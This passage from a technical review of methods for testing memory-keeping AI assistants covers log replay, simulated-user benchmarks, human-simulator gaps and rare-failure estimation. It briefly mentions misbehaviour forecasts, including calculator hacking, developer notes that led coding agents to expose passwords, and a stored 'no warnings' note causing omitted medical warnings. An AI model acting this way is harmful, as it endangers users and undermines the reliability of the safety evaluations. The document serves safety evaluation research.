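A developer who tested only on GPT-4.1's conversations would set the system to retrieve 10 notes instead of 30. That setting scores 0.016 lower when the system holds its own conversations, so the off-policy test picked the wrong winner, but the loss was small. The off-policy and on-policy rankings of the ten systems have a correlation of about 0.79. With only 20 simulated users, some changes in rank between systems with similar scores may be due to chance.

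Cheng and colleagues suggest that memory systems depend heavily on their own way of conversing, and that plain language models are less sensitive because they converse more alike. The ranking of language models did change less, but mainly because their scores were further apart. Their scores changed slightly more on average, by 0.018 for the eight language models with the conversation in context, compared with 0.014 for the ten memory designs. The largest change in either group was in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose score fell from 0.269 to 0.204.

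### Replacing a model's earlier replies

A more direct experiment changes only the model's own words. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, gave five models tasks such as writing code, solving mathematics problems and querying databases, with the instructions for each task spread over several turns. After each conversation, the researchers replaced every model reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the same model write the final reply again.

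Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, but the effects on individual tasks and models were often larger and went in both directions. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that involve calling functions and fell by 0.133 on code. DeepSeek V3.2's overall score fell by 0.149, while the other four models improved. Shorter contexts do not seem to explain the gain. In a subset of 264 conversations, replacing the replies with a single word raised scores by 0.069, and replacing them with filler of the same length raised scores by 0.068.

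On pass-or-fail tasks, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. The success rate rose by less than 6 percentage points, although about 26% of outcomes changed. Some of these outcomes might have changed even if the researchers had rerun the original conversation unchanged. In a separate check of 60 selected changes, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

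To find out which replies mattered, the researchers replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than a single complete instruction would have. After each replacement, the model answered the remaining logged user messages again. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the outcome, partly because the researchers had selected poor conversations and made about six attempts on each. The size of the effect had almost no relation to how close the replaced reply was to the end of the conversation, so a tester can't assume that only the last few off-policy replies matter.

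*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) proposes that a model's own replies can do harm because each one contains an interpretation of the task, and an early misunderstanding can persist after the user has supplied the missing information. The paper states that earlier replies lower the chance of a correct answer on average, but the results for code and for DeepSeek show that this effect does not hold for every task or model. Earlier replies may also contain useful work, such as a half-finished program.

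Neither experiment tests exactly what happens when a candidate inherits another model's replies. "Acknowledged" differs much more from a normal reply than GPT-5.2's wording differs from GPT-5.4's. The user's messages also stayed fixed, so the measured effect leaves out how a user would have reacted to different replies.

### Old prefixes and an imperfect environment

OpenAI could study the real substitution once GPT-5.4 was in service. Williams and colleagues had the model regenerate replies in both its own conversations and GPT-5.2's, which let them separate two sources of error in the forecasts.

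The first comparison is between GPT-5.4's simulated and real replies in its own conversations. The model and the kind of conversation are the same, so any difference comes from the replay environment, such as how it handles search and other tools. The second compares GPT-5.4's simulated replies in its own conversations with its simulated replies in GPT-5.2's conversations. The model and environment are the same, so the difference comes from the prefixes.

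In the categories with the largest errors, including calculator hacking, the environment mattered much more than the prefixes. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a technical difference, which they have since fixed, between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind the live product.

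A factor of 2.5 is still a large error for some decisions. The environment and prefix errors can also partly cancel, so fixing the environment could make some forecasts worse.

The prefix error may include the effect of changes in users and their questions as well as the effect of the old model's replies, because GPT-5.2's conversations took place in December and January and GPT-5.4's in March. The effect of the old replies alone could be smaller than the total, or larger if the two effects worked in opposite directions. Williams and colleagues also warn that their results, which come from successive models in one series, do not show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. For example, a candidate that could run a week-long project when its predecessor could not would have conversations unlike any in the predecessor's logs.

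### One reply and a memory of many sessions

OpenAI's result suggests that old prefixes are a modest problem, while the other two experiments show that an assistant's earlier words can change what it later remembers or gets right. OpenAI's study measured something different from the other two. A forecast of misbehaviour requires only the average rate over hundreds of thousands of replies. If old prefixes make some replies worse and others better, the average may change much less than individual replies do, as happened in the "Acknowledged" experiment.

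Many ordinary messages also need little or no history. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that 36.4% of user turns in the real conversations it examined made sense on their own. Response quality often stayed about the same when the researchers replaced all earlier replies with one-sentence summaries or kept only the latest exchange. In such cases, it makes little difference which model wrote the earlier replies. A prefix that ends with the user's first message contains no earlier replies. AMemGym's questions, by contrast, all depend on facts from past conversations, so they expose differences in state that ordinary traffic would rarely reveal.

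Whether the history keeps the user's full words could also matter. When the conversation is in context, a candidate can reread them even if the old model misunderstood them, but a memory store contains only what the old model wrote down. In the dinner example, the missing shellfish note could affect every later meal plan, and new notes might build on the omission. This is a plausible reason to expect larger errors over many sessions, but AMemGym gives it little support, since average scores changed about as much for models with the whole conversation in context.

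The small prefix effect fits Williams and colleagues' earlier finding that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. But those simulations still started from a logged prefix, so the candidate never wrote its side of the conversation from the beginning. If a model's weights change during use, the old replies in such a prefix would become training data.

A developer can use models it has already released to measure the error over long histories. It would run the current model through its predecessor's linked sessions, with the old replies in place, and compare its failure rate with the rate in real accounts that have used the current model for just as long. It could then repeat the run, keeping only the users' turns and letting the current model write its own replies. If one method overestimates the real rate and the other underestimates it, the developer would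 have a rough range for the next candidate's failure rate.

Another option is to use the log only for the early part of a history and have the candidate write the rest. With a memory that keeps 90% of its content after each session, the influence of the old replies falls below 1% after 44 sessions. Those sessions require a user who reacts to what the candidate writes.

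## Simulating users over weeks and months

A *simulated user* is a program, usually a language model, that plays a person and reacts to whatever the tested system writes. It can therefore answer questions that don't appear in logs recorded with an older model. For a ten-minute conversation, a short instruction to act as a customer may be enough. Over several months, the simulated person also needs circumstances that change now and then, and the tester has to track those changes to know what the assistant should remember.

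### Planning a life from the test questions

AMemGym, the benchmark whose off-policy test picked the wrong memory setting, is a full example of such a simulation. Cheng and colleagues work backwards. They first decide what they will ask the assistant, and then construct a user whose life changes the right answers. GPT-4.1 does most of the writing. For an invented nurse, the steps would be:

1. The program draws a profile from a public pool of 100,000 synthetic people. This one is a 42-year-old nurse.
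2. The model writes questions she might ask at any time in the coming months, such as how to fit exercise into her week. It lists the facts on which good advice depends, here her shifts (day, night or rotating) and her knee (healthy or injured), and merges facts that overlap between questions.
3. It picks a starting value for each fact and changes a few of them in every period, with life events to explain the changes. In the third period, the hospital reopens a ward and she moves to nights.
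4. It writes opening messages that imply the current facts without stating them. She might ask which curtains are dark enough for sleeping at noon. A separate prompt tries to infer the facts from the message alone, and another rewrites messages that are too vague.
5. The model plays the nurse in a conversation that starts from one of these messages.
6. After each period, the assistant answers all the test questions. They are multiple-choice, with options that suit different combinations of facts. Three kinds of shift and two conditions of the knee give six options.

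The benchmark has 20 profiles with 10 questions each. The base version covers 10 periods of change, with about 47 sessions per user and four exchanges per session. A harder version covers 20 periods, with about 82 sessions per user and ten exchanges per session. The assistant answers each question once before anything changes and once per period, for a total of 2,200 answers in the base version and 4,200 in the harder one.

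Cheng and colleagues estimate that constructing one simulated user costs $0.40 and playing that user with GPT-4.1 costs $0.17, while running GPT-4.1 as the tested assistant costs about $13. Most of the budget for a longer simulation would therefore go to the system under test.

Every language model tested chose the right answer more than 80% of the time when it received the current facts directly. As the history grew, most fell below half of their own best score, and some did no better than guessing in the later periods. To find the cause of these failures, the tester also asks the assistant about each fact separately. If the assistant correctly answers that the nurse works nights and has a bad knee but still recommends a morning run, it has failed to use its memory. If it gets the night shifts wrong, the tester checks whether it could answer correctly right after she mentioned them. If it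 couldn't, the error is a writing failure. If it could but later lost the fact, the error is a reading failure. The design that keeps notes in context had failure rates of 29% for writing, 24% for reading and 12% for use.

### What the script leaves out

The simulated nurse may not end a conversation, and she may not reveal any tracked fact beyond what her opening message implies. The second rule gives every assistant the same information, which makes scores comparable. But it also removes the advantage that some assistants would gain in real use by asking questions. In the earlier dinner example, the candidate learned about a shellfish allergy because it asked why the user couldn't eat salmon. If that allergy were a tracked fact in AMemGym, the simulated user would avoid the question.

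The program also writes the life events and opening messages before the first conversation. The simulated user reacts to the assistant within a session, but her next session opens with the same message whatever the assistant has told her. If the assistant's exercise plan would have injured her knee, the injury can't appear in the script. The history is on-policy, but it lacks most of the feedback from one month to the next.

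Human annotators checked the results. They examined 200 items to see whether the conversations conveyed the scheduled facts, and gave an average score of 99.1%. The simulated user's words were consistent with the recorded facts in 99.2% of 748 items from 40 conversations. On a sample of 100 test questions, two annotators agreed with the benchmark's answers 96% and 94% of the time, and with each other 92% of the time.

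These are good results, but they measure how closely simulated users follow the script. A simulated nurse who mentions her night shifts in a perfectly composed paragraph passes both checks, even if real nurses don't write to assistants that way.

### Crowded months and hidden facts

AMemGym simulates light users, who hold about one session a week if each period is a month. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) presents Memora, a benchmark with much heavier users. It follows ten professional personas over a week, a month or a quarter, with an average of 155, 615 and 1,991 sessions respectively, or about 22 a day. Neither pace is wrong, but a tester who wants a deployment rate has to weight such users by their share of real use.

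Memora's simulator keeps a record of each persona's preferences, activities and goals, and updates it after every session. In the quarterly version, an average persona's record changes 1,171 times, and 63% of these changes are additions, 18% are revisions and 19% are deletions. Some sessions, such as casual chats and requests for clarification, leave the record unchanged. They make up about 41% of the quarterly sessions if each change has its own session.

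Neutral sessions make the test more realistic, because much ordinary use tells an assistant nothing lasting about its user. They leave the user's record unchanged but can still change the state of the tested system. An assistant may store a useless note about a casual chat, and a model with fast weights updates those weights on any text it reads. In Al-Tawaha and colleagues' experiment, harmless developer notes made coding agents expose passwords, and those notes would also count as neutral by Memora's definition.

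Memora's questions need more of the history than those of earlier benchmarks. An average quarterly question draws on 28 sessions, compared with 1.9 in LongMemEval, an earlier test of chat memory. Its scoring also penalises assistants that use outdated facts:

score = max(0, P − λ(1 − F))

P is the share of currently valid facts that the answer includes, F is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out, and λ is the share of the question's criteria that concern outdated facts. If a question has three valid facts and one outdated one, λ is 0.25. An answer that contains all four scores 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.75, although it would score 1 on recall alone. Uddin and colleagues report that models often reused outdated information and that dedicated memory systems helped only slightly.

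Language models write both sides of Memora's conversations in advance. Three models must agree that a conversation expresses the intended change and adds no other facts, and people then check 5% of each persona's conversations. If they find a single error, the whole batch is rejected. The tested assistant reads the finished history but never takes part in it. Researchers can therefore generate very long histories once and reuse them, but the histories are off-policy for every system tested.

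A third benchmark, *MEMAUDIT* (2026), examines the memory itself. Ma, Zhou and colleagues gave each of 50 simulated users 31 hidden facts, 1,550 in all, covering skills, knowledge, past events, self-image and preferences about how an assistant should help. Each fact has a matching task that might bring it up without naming it. A second model, which sees only the task's wording, rejects or rewrites any task that gives the fact away. Each simulated user then works through the tasks with an assistant that keeps its memory throughout.

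Afterwards, a language model tries to reconstruct the hidden facts, first from everything the assistant stored and then from only the five items that the assistant's search returns for each fact. A judge grades each reconstruction from 0 to 1. Across five memory systems, the average score was about 0.6 with full access and lower with search. Nearly every assistant, including one with no memory, completed nearly every task, so task success was almost useless for measuring what had accumulated in memory.

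Ma and colleagues attribute low scores to four causes. The task may have given no occasion for a fact to come up, the assistant may never have approached the subject, the simulated user may have said too little about it when asked, or the conversation may have revealed the fact and the memory lost it. Only the last is a memory failure. Separating these causes would be useful in any long simulation, since a reticent simulated user can make the assistant seem forgetful.

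| | AMemGym | Memora | MemAudit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| History per user | 47 or 82 sessions | 155 to 1,991 sessions | One task per hidden fact (31 facts) |
| Who writes the assistant's side | The tested assistant | Another model, in advance | The tested assistant |
| What the tester scores | Answers after each period | Answers, with a penalty for outdated facts | Facts recoverable from the memory |

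All three benchmarks have so far tested systems that keep their state in context or in a store. AMemGym and Memora could also test a model that rewrites its own weights, because they score answers. MemAudit's method would need changes, because a reader can't inspect weights the way it inspects stored notes.

### Sandboxes for whole trajectories

These benchmarks measure what an assistant remembers, but a safety test also has to measure what it has become willing to do. For this, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose *trajectory elicitation sandboxes*, which would run many copies of a system in parallel through long controlled histories, with inputs from three sources.

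Evaluators would set some of the inputs, which would let them repeat a condition exactly or stage an attack over many sessions. Simulated users and environments would supply others and react to the system's outputs. The system would choose the rest itself, as an agent does when it decides which file to open. Feedback could come from fixed rules, simulated people or the system's own reflection. At regular intervals, the sandbox would pause learning, test the system's abilities and tendencies, and then let the history continue.

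Parts of the sandbox already exist. AMemGym has reactive users and regular questions, and Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran their safety probes in read-only mode. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose the whole sandbox but report no working version. They recommend extending existing benchmarks for today's context and memory systems before anyone relies on the approach for systems that change their weights.

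Suspending learning could be difficult in such systems. Tandon and colleagues' model, for example, normally trains on a long text while reading it. With that training switched off, it would process a long probe differently than it would in normal use.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also want to use the recorded histories to train monitors that forecast a deployed system's behaviour from its current state and likely inputs. They name two obstacles. Small differences between histories may grow until prediction fails, as in weather forecasting. A system may also have several stable patterns of behaviour, each reachable only from certain starting points. One bad history would prove that the danger exists, but histories that all end well can't prove the system safe, because the simulated users may never have done what leads to the bad pattern. Simulated users therefore need to behave in varied ways,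 and limited variety is a known weakness of current simulators.

### Comparisons with human users

Two studies from 2026 used people instead of simulated customers in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The customer is normally a language model with written instructions. The agent uses tools to change orders or flight bookings, and a program checks whether the database ends up in the correct state.

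In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. They measured similarity on an index from 0 to 100 that combined conversational behaviour, task success and ratings of the agent. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

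The simulators were too cooperative and too alike. They gave complete information early, whereas people gave it bit by bit. When the agent made a mistake, the simulators tended to change course without objecting. Zhou and colleagues conclude that this creates an "easy mode" in which agents succeed more often than they do with people. The simulators also rated the agents too generously, with GPT-5.1's overall ratings too high by 18% of the scale. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users.

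In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated customers understated an agent's success rate on the hardest retail tasks and overstated it on some easier ones. They ran GPT-4o as the agent five times on each task with a simulated customer, then picked three tasks at each level of success, from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the same customers with the same agent. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs. Averaged over all levels, its success rate was 45.2% with Americans and 50% with the simulator, the latter fixed by the design of the sample.

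Part of the first gap may come from how the researchers chose the tasks. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks were probably just difficult. This doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39%. With only three tasks at each level, the exact figures matter less than the conclusion that one can't correct a simulated rate by subtracting a constant.

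The simulated customers used polite expressions in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for the human customers, and asked questions about twice as often. On Zhou and colleagues' index, this difference in politeness would score 2 × 19.9 / (39.2 + 19.9), or 67 out of 100. The formula compares averages, so a simulator whose users are all moderately polite could score 100 even if half the real users are effusive and half are curt.

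The simulators represented some people less accurately than others. Agents succeeded with 50.6% of the American participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. The gap between simulated and human success rates, averaged across difficulty levels, was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A test with only the default simulator would have missed much of this difference.

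Failures also had different causes. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with human users. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures and 24% of the human ones, and the user alone for 40% and 62%, respectively. People misread their instructions or carried out only part of them. Test histories for a system with memory should include such mistakes, because the system may store a wrong order number or a half-finished request.

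Both studies also have a weakness in their human data, because the participants were acting out written instructions for a fictional customer. A real customer whose refund has gone missing may be less patient than a participant playing one, so the gap between simulators and real customers could be larger than either study found.

Replacing one simulator with another can also change the result. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulating the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. But Cheng and colleagues found that the choice of simulator made little difference in AMemGym, probably because the simulator there has less to do. It receives opening messages that are already written and can't reveal the facts that matter.

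### How small errors could build up

Every comparison so far covers single conversations, so the effect on state that accumulates over months can only be inferred. It could be much larger than the effect on one session. Suppose an assistant stores a wrong fact about its user, and a real user has a 10% chance of correcting it in each session. After 20 sessions, the error remains in about 12% of histories. If a simulated user has only a 3% chance of correcting it in each session, the error remains in about 54%.

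In this example, an overly agreeable user makes the assistant look worse, although agreeable users inflate success in short tests. Complete, well-ordered messages would make the assistant look better, because they give the memory cleaner material than real users do. The direction of the error over a long history is therefore unknown, so a tester can't assume that simulated results are too optimistic.

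Generous ratings are a particular problem for systems that learn from feedback, such as the imaginary CodeBot. A simulated user who approves of nearly everything gives a wrong measurement and also teaches the system something different from what real users would. Nobody appears to have measured this effect with a model that updates its weights.

Developers who tune a memory system against simulated users also risk fitting it to the simulator's way of talking. Cheng and colleagues let an agent rewrite its own note-taking instructions based on feedback from AMemGym, and its memory score rose from 0.172 to 0.197. Some of that gain could come from learning how GPT-4.1 talks, and finding out would require a test with human users.

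### Keeping a person in character

In a long simulation, a simulated user may gradually lose the traits it started with, a problem called *persona drift*. A curt user may become chatty, or a sceptical one may start agreeing with everything. AMemGym limits this by giving the model the user's profile again before each message. MemAudit relies on very detailed profiles to keep each user's voice stable across dozens of unrelated tasks.

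There is little evidence on how well such measures work. The closest is AMemGym's 99.2% consistency score, but it covers only factual contradictions, so it would not reflect a change in temperament, such as a simulated user's patience doubling by the tenth month.

Real people change a little over time, so simulated users should too. Judging by the Copilot logs, a realistic set of simulated users would differ greatly from one another, and each would change only slightly. Current simulators produce users who are too alike from the start.

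### Borrowing habits from real logs

The best-tested remedy is to copy users' habits from real conversations. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine assistants on mathematics problems or on writing a document. GPT-4o then played the same users. Given only the task and some background, it averaged 88 words per message in the mathematics conversations, while people averaged 16.

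GPT-4o next extracted a profile from each real conversation. A profile could include what the user knew, what kind of document they wanted, how they wrote and how they responded to suggestions. When the simulator was given the most useful parts of the profile and a length limit, its messages in mathematics fell to 24 words. Its ratings of the assistants also came closer to the human ones, with the rank correlation rising from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. A simulated conversation cost about $0.10, compared with $5 to $7 for a human one.

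A tester can't fix a simulator just by describing the user in more detail. For mathematics, a profile containing only how the person interacts worked best, and adding other traits made the model follow that interaction style less closely. The model also had trouble making grammatical mistakes and avoiding formal mathematical notation.

A correlation of 0.7 is useful for ranking assistants, but it doesn't show whether a failure rate is accurate. The test was also easier than predicting a user's future behavior, because each profile came from the conversation that the simulator then imitated. A stricter test would build the profile from a person's first three months of conversations and compare the simulation with the next three. Dou and colleagues studied only single sessions and left multiple sessions for future work.

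Another approach is to train a model on the users' side of real conversations. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) presents UserLM-8B, a small model trained this way, and reports that assistants performed worse with it than with ordinary models playing the user. The paper attributes this to more realistic conditions, but a simulator that wrote confusing requests would also lower scores. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, UserLM-8B scored 62.0, well below GPT-4o's 71.2. It reacted to errors more like a person than GPT-4o did, but was much less realistic in how it gave out information. Training on real users may capture their manner better than their ability to pursue a detailed goal, though a single small model is weak evidence.

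Simulations of long histories should include habits from the logs that only show up over time, such as how long someone waits between sessions, how often they return to an old subject and whether they correct a mistake the next day. Finding these habits requires linked sessions from the same person, which raises the same privacy problems as replaying a whole history. A company could reduce those problems by using the logs to estimate how common each habit is and then generating fictional users with the same mix of habits.

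### Simulated distress

Even with more realistic simulated users, testers could not answer some questions. Suppose a tester wants to know whether an assistant that always takes the user's side makes people more isolated. A simulated user could talk to the assistant for forty sessions and then report having stopped seeing friends. Li and colleagues, in their position paper on the lessons of social media, argue that simulated distress, trust or dependence does not establish those outcomes in people.

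The objection is sound, because a language model playing a lonely person has no real friends to lose. Its report reflects its instructions and the stories in its training data, so a tester who writes a vulnerable character may just get back the decline that the description implied.

Research with people can contradict expectations. Li and colleagues describe a four-week trial of chatbot use in which the assigned conditions had no significant effect on the measured outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes, but because they chose how much to use it, the trial could not show that the extra use was the cause. No simulation could settle that question, because the tester would already need to know how heavy use affects people in order to simulate it.

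Simulated users can still provide evidence about the assistant, because its replies are real outputs. Li and colleagues suggest testing whether the assistant grows more certain about an unresolved quarrel, brings up a fear from an earlier conversation in an unrelated setting, or keeps leaving out other points of view. They also suggest varying the order of disclosures, the pauses between sessions and the memory settings. A tester could report that the assistant endorsed the user's version of events in 38 of 40 sessions, but would need human participants to find out how those endorsements affect people.

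## Oversampling rare patterns of use

Some failures are too rare to appear in an ordinary sample of replayed or simulated histories. To estimate how often such a failure occurs, a tester can either run far more histories, or sample the dangerous kinds more often than real users produce them and then correct the estimate for the oversampling.

### The limit of plain sampling

The detection limit in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 audit was 2.9 per 100,000 replies. Williams and colleagues required a failure to appear at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds of failure. To keep the chance of missing any of them at 5%, they set the chance of missing each kind at 0.5%. The detection limit is therefore the lowest rate at which a failure has at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times.

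For rare events, the number of appearances in N conversations roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = Nθ, where θ is the failure's true rate. The condition is then

e^(−λ) (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ⁹/9!) = 0.005

which gives λ ≈ 20. A failure has to be common enough to produce 20 cases on average before the tester can count on seeing ten. Dividing 20 by 700,000 gives 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000.

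A more sensitive audit would help only modestly. If a single case were enough for detection, the condition would be e^(−λ) = 0.005, which gives λ = 5.3 and a detectable rate of 1 in 132,000. Under the original rule, finding a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would take 200 million conversations.

Whole histories cost much more than single replies. At AMemGym's $13 or so per simulated user, 700,000 histories would cost about $9 million and could still miss failures rarer than 1 in 35,000 histories. Williams and colleagues suggest that later versions of their method could skew the sample towards conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correct for the skew, but they did not test this.

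### Weighting rare histories

To skew a sample of histories, the tester changes how the users behave and lets the tested model write its own replies as usual. *Importance sampling* then estimates the failure rate as

p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(H) F(H)

where n is the number of histories, F(H) is 1 if history H contains the failure and 0 otherwise, and w(H) is the importance weight, the history's probability in deployment divided by its probability in the test. The model's replies are equally likely in both settings, so they cancel. Only the users' choices remain:

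w(H) = Π p_user(x(t) | g(t)) / q_user(x(t) | g(t))

Here g(t) is everything that came before input x(t), p_user describes real users and q_user describes the users in the test.

Suppose 1 user in 1,000 tells an assistant early on to stop giving warnings, and months later asks it a medical question. In 2% of these histories the assistant leaves out a warning that matters. Assume for now that nobody else encounters this failure, so the true rate is 2 per 100,000 histories. A plain sample of 10,000 histories would contain no failures about 82% of the time. The tester instead draws half of the 10,000 from the rare pattern:

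| | Rare pattern | All other histories |
|---|---|---|
| Share in deployment | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Share in the test | 50% | 50% |
| Weight | 0.002 | 1.998 |
| Expected failures in the test | 100 | 0 |
| Expected failures after weighting | 0.2 | 0 |

Dividing 0.2 by 10,000 gives the correct rate of 2 per 100,000. The variance per history is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.002², or about 0.00000004, compared with 0.00002 for plain sampling. The standard error is therefore 10% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 5 million histories to reach the same standard error.

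The usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², puts the 10,000 histories at about 5,000, because it measures how well the sample estimates quantities unrelated to the rare pattern, such as average reply length. The skewed sample is worse than a plain one for estimating those quantities, but 500 times better for estimating the failure it was designed for. A report should therefore give both the effective sample size and the variance of the failure estimate.

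The estimated failure rate can be no more accurate than the pattern's assumed share of deployment. In 100,000 linked histories, a pattern with a share of 1 in 1,000 would appear about 100 times, so the measured share would itself have an error of 10%. If the share is a guess that is off by a factor of three, the estimated failure rate will be off by the same factor.

Where in the history the tester applies the skew also matters. In the example, the tester chooses the type of user once, at the start, so each weight contains one ratio. Suppose the tester instead raised the chance that a user complains about a refusal from 5% to 20% in each of 50 sessions. The ratios would multiply, as they did for histories written by another model, and the effective size of 10,000 histories would fall to about 14. Making a rare type of user common is therefore much safer than making every user behave a little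 more oddly in every session.

The method should also work for a model that rewrites its weights, because it doesn't depend on where the system keeps its state. Apparently no one has tried it on such a model.

### Large weights and missing patterns

Now suppose that the other histories can fail too, at a rate of 1 in a million. The true overall rate rises to 2.1 per 100,000. The test includes 5,000 of these histories, and there is a 99.5% chance that none fails, in which case the tester reports about 2.0 per 100,000. If one does fail, its weight of 1.998 makes it count as much as 999 failures in the rare pattern, and the estimate jumps to about 22 per 100,000.

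The estimate is still correct on average over many repeated tests, but a single test shows little sign of the problem. In a typical sample, the calculated standard error is 0.2 per 100,000, while the true standard error, which allows for the occasional jump, is 1.4. The jump gets larger as the test is skewed further toward the rare pattern. If 99% of the test histories came from that pattern, an ordinary history would have a weight of 99.9, and a single failure in an ordinary history would push the estimate to nearly 500 times the true rate.

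Large weights also magnify mistakes by the grader. If a grader wrongly flags 1 safe history in 10,000, the 5,000 ordinary histories produce about one false alarm every two tests, and each false alarm adds 20 per 100,000 to an estimate that should be 2.1 per 100,000. Few flagged cases have large weights, so a person can read all of them.

A tester can limit the weights by drawing a share α of the sample from the deployed distribution. No weight can then exceed 1/α.

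Weighting cannot correct for patterns that the test never draws. Suppose 1 user in 10,000 shares an account with a relative, and the assistant mixes up the two people's medical notes in 30% of these histories. This raises the true failure rate from 2.1 to 5.1 per 100,000. If the simulator has no shared accounts, the estimate still settles at 2.1, and a larger sample only makes it look more certain. A standard check is whether the weights average 1. Here they would average 0.9999, but the sampling error of that average is about 0.01, so the check would almost certainly pass.

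Drawing half of the sample from real histories would allow it to include shared accounts, although the chance of getting at least one in 5,000 draws would be less than half. The sample could still miss failures that depend on abilities the old model lacked.

### Branching from saved runs

Importance sampling requires the tester to know in advance which users are risky, whereas *multilevel splitting* requires only a way to recognise that a run is getting closer to the failure. The tester saves runs that reach an intermediate condition, continues each of them many times, and estimates the probability of the failure by multiplying the probabilities of reaching each stage from the one before.

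In the example, the assistant might first store a note that the user wants no warnings, then leave a warning out of a harmless answer, and finally leave one out of a dangerous answer. Suppose each step happens in 1% of the runs that have completed the one before:

| Stage | Starting point | Runs | Runs that reach the next condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note stored | Fresh state | 1,000 | 10 |
| Harmless warning omitted | 100 copies of each of the 10 saved runs | 1,000 | 10 |
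| Dangerous warning omitted | 100 copies of each of the 10 saved runs | 1,000 | 10 |

The estimated probability of failure is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, and the estimate takes 3,000 runs. Plain sampling would need about 10 million runs to produce ten such failures. The later runs among the 3,000 are also shorter, because they start partway through a history.

*Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes the same procedure for computer networks. When a simulated run reaches a level, the program stores a checkpoint with everything needed to restart the run from there. It then draws checkpoints at random and continues the run from each one with new random inputs.

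The comparison with 10 million runs somewhat overstates the benefit of splitting. Each stage estimates its 1% success rate from only about ten successes, and the errors combine to about 57% of the final estimate. A plain sample with ten failures would have an error of about 32%. Plain sampling could match the precision of the 3,000 branched runs with about 3 million runs, so splitting reduces the number of runs by a factor of about 1,000. Using more stages with higher success rates lowers the error. For example, six stages with a 10% success rate and 500 runs each also take 3,000 runs in total, but the error is about 34%.

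These error figures assume that all saved runs at a stage have the same chance of going further. Suppose instead that 1 saved run in 10 has a 10% chance and the rest have none. The average chance is still 1%, but about a third of the time a set of ten saved runs would include none that can go further, and the estimate would be zero. A thousand continuations of ten histories provide much less information than a thousand separate histories, so the tester should repeat the whole procedure several times from the fresh state and compare the results.

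The number of copies also needs care. According to *A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation* (2026), Glasserman and colleagues showed in 1999 that it affects both the variance and the amount of computation. When 1% of runs succeed, making 100 copies of each successful run keeps the number of runs constant. With 50 copies it halves at every stage, and with 200 it doubles.

Splitting doesn't help if the intermediate condition predicts the failure poorly. A tester might branch whenever the store reaches 1,000 notes, expecting fuller memories to be more dangerous. If the danger comes from a single note about warnings, the runs saved at that point are no more likely to fail than the others, and failure in the last stage is still almost as rare as the original event. Every failure also has to pass through the chosen conditions. If storing the note is one of those conditions, but the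 assistant sometimes omits a needed warning without storing it, the product of the stage probabilities leaves those cases out and the estimate is too low.

The tester can score each run, for instance by how many warnings the assistant has omitted, and use the results to set the levels instead of writing down conditions. After 500 runs, the tester keeps the 50 with the highest scores and uses the lowest score among them as the next level. This still requires a score that rises before the failure happens.

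The continuations must also be random. If the tested model and the simulated user both always pick their most likely token, 100 copies of a saved run will produce the same history 100 times. The randomness must match that found in deployment, because a higher sampling temperature (a setting that makes a model's word choices more random) would change the rate being estimated.

### Testing each stage from a prepared state

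An apparently simpler method is to write the intermediate states by hand, test each stage separately and multiply the results. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses this practice for tests of dangerous capabilities, where an agent starts at each milestone of a long task from a prepared state. The paper's guarantees hold only if the agent is never more likely to succeed in deployment than from the prepared state, whatever happened earlier in the run, and the test cannot check this condition.

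Multiplying the success rates of separate steps can underestimate the chance of completing them all when the steps depend on the same hidden factor. Suppose this factor is present in a fraction r of runs, and every step succeeds when it is present and fails when it is absent. If two steps are each tested from a fresh start, each succeeds with probability r, so multiplying gives r². The true probability of completing both is r. If r is 1%, the estimate is 1 in 10,000 when the true probability is 1 in 100. A user's habits could be such a factor, because someone who talks an assistant into storing a bad note may also be someone who asks the questions that make the note dangerous. Testing from saved runs avoids this particular error because each checkpoint keeps the user who led to it.

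The same analysis shows how much it matters whether a system keeps its state. Suppose an agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, this record supports, with 97.5% confidence, a completion probability of at most 1% over up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports that bound for only 10 attempts.

### Rare outputs of language models

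Published work on rare failures in language models has mostly sampled single inputs or single replies. None of the studies below samples histories that develop over many sessions.

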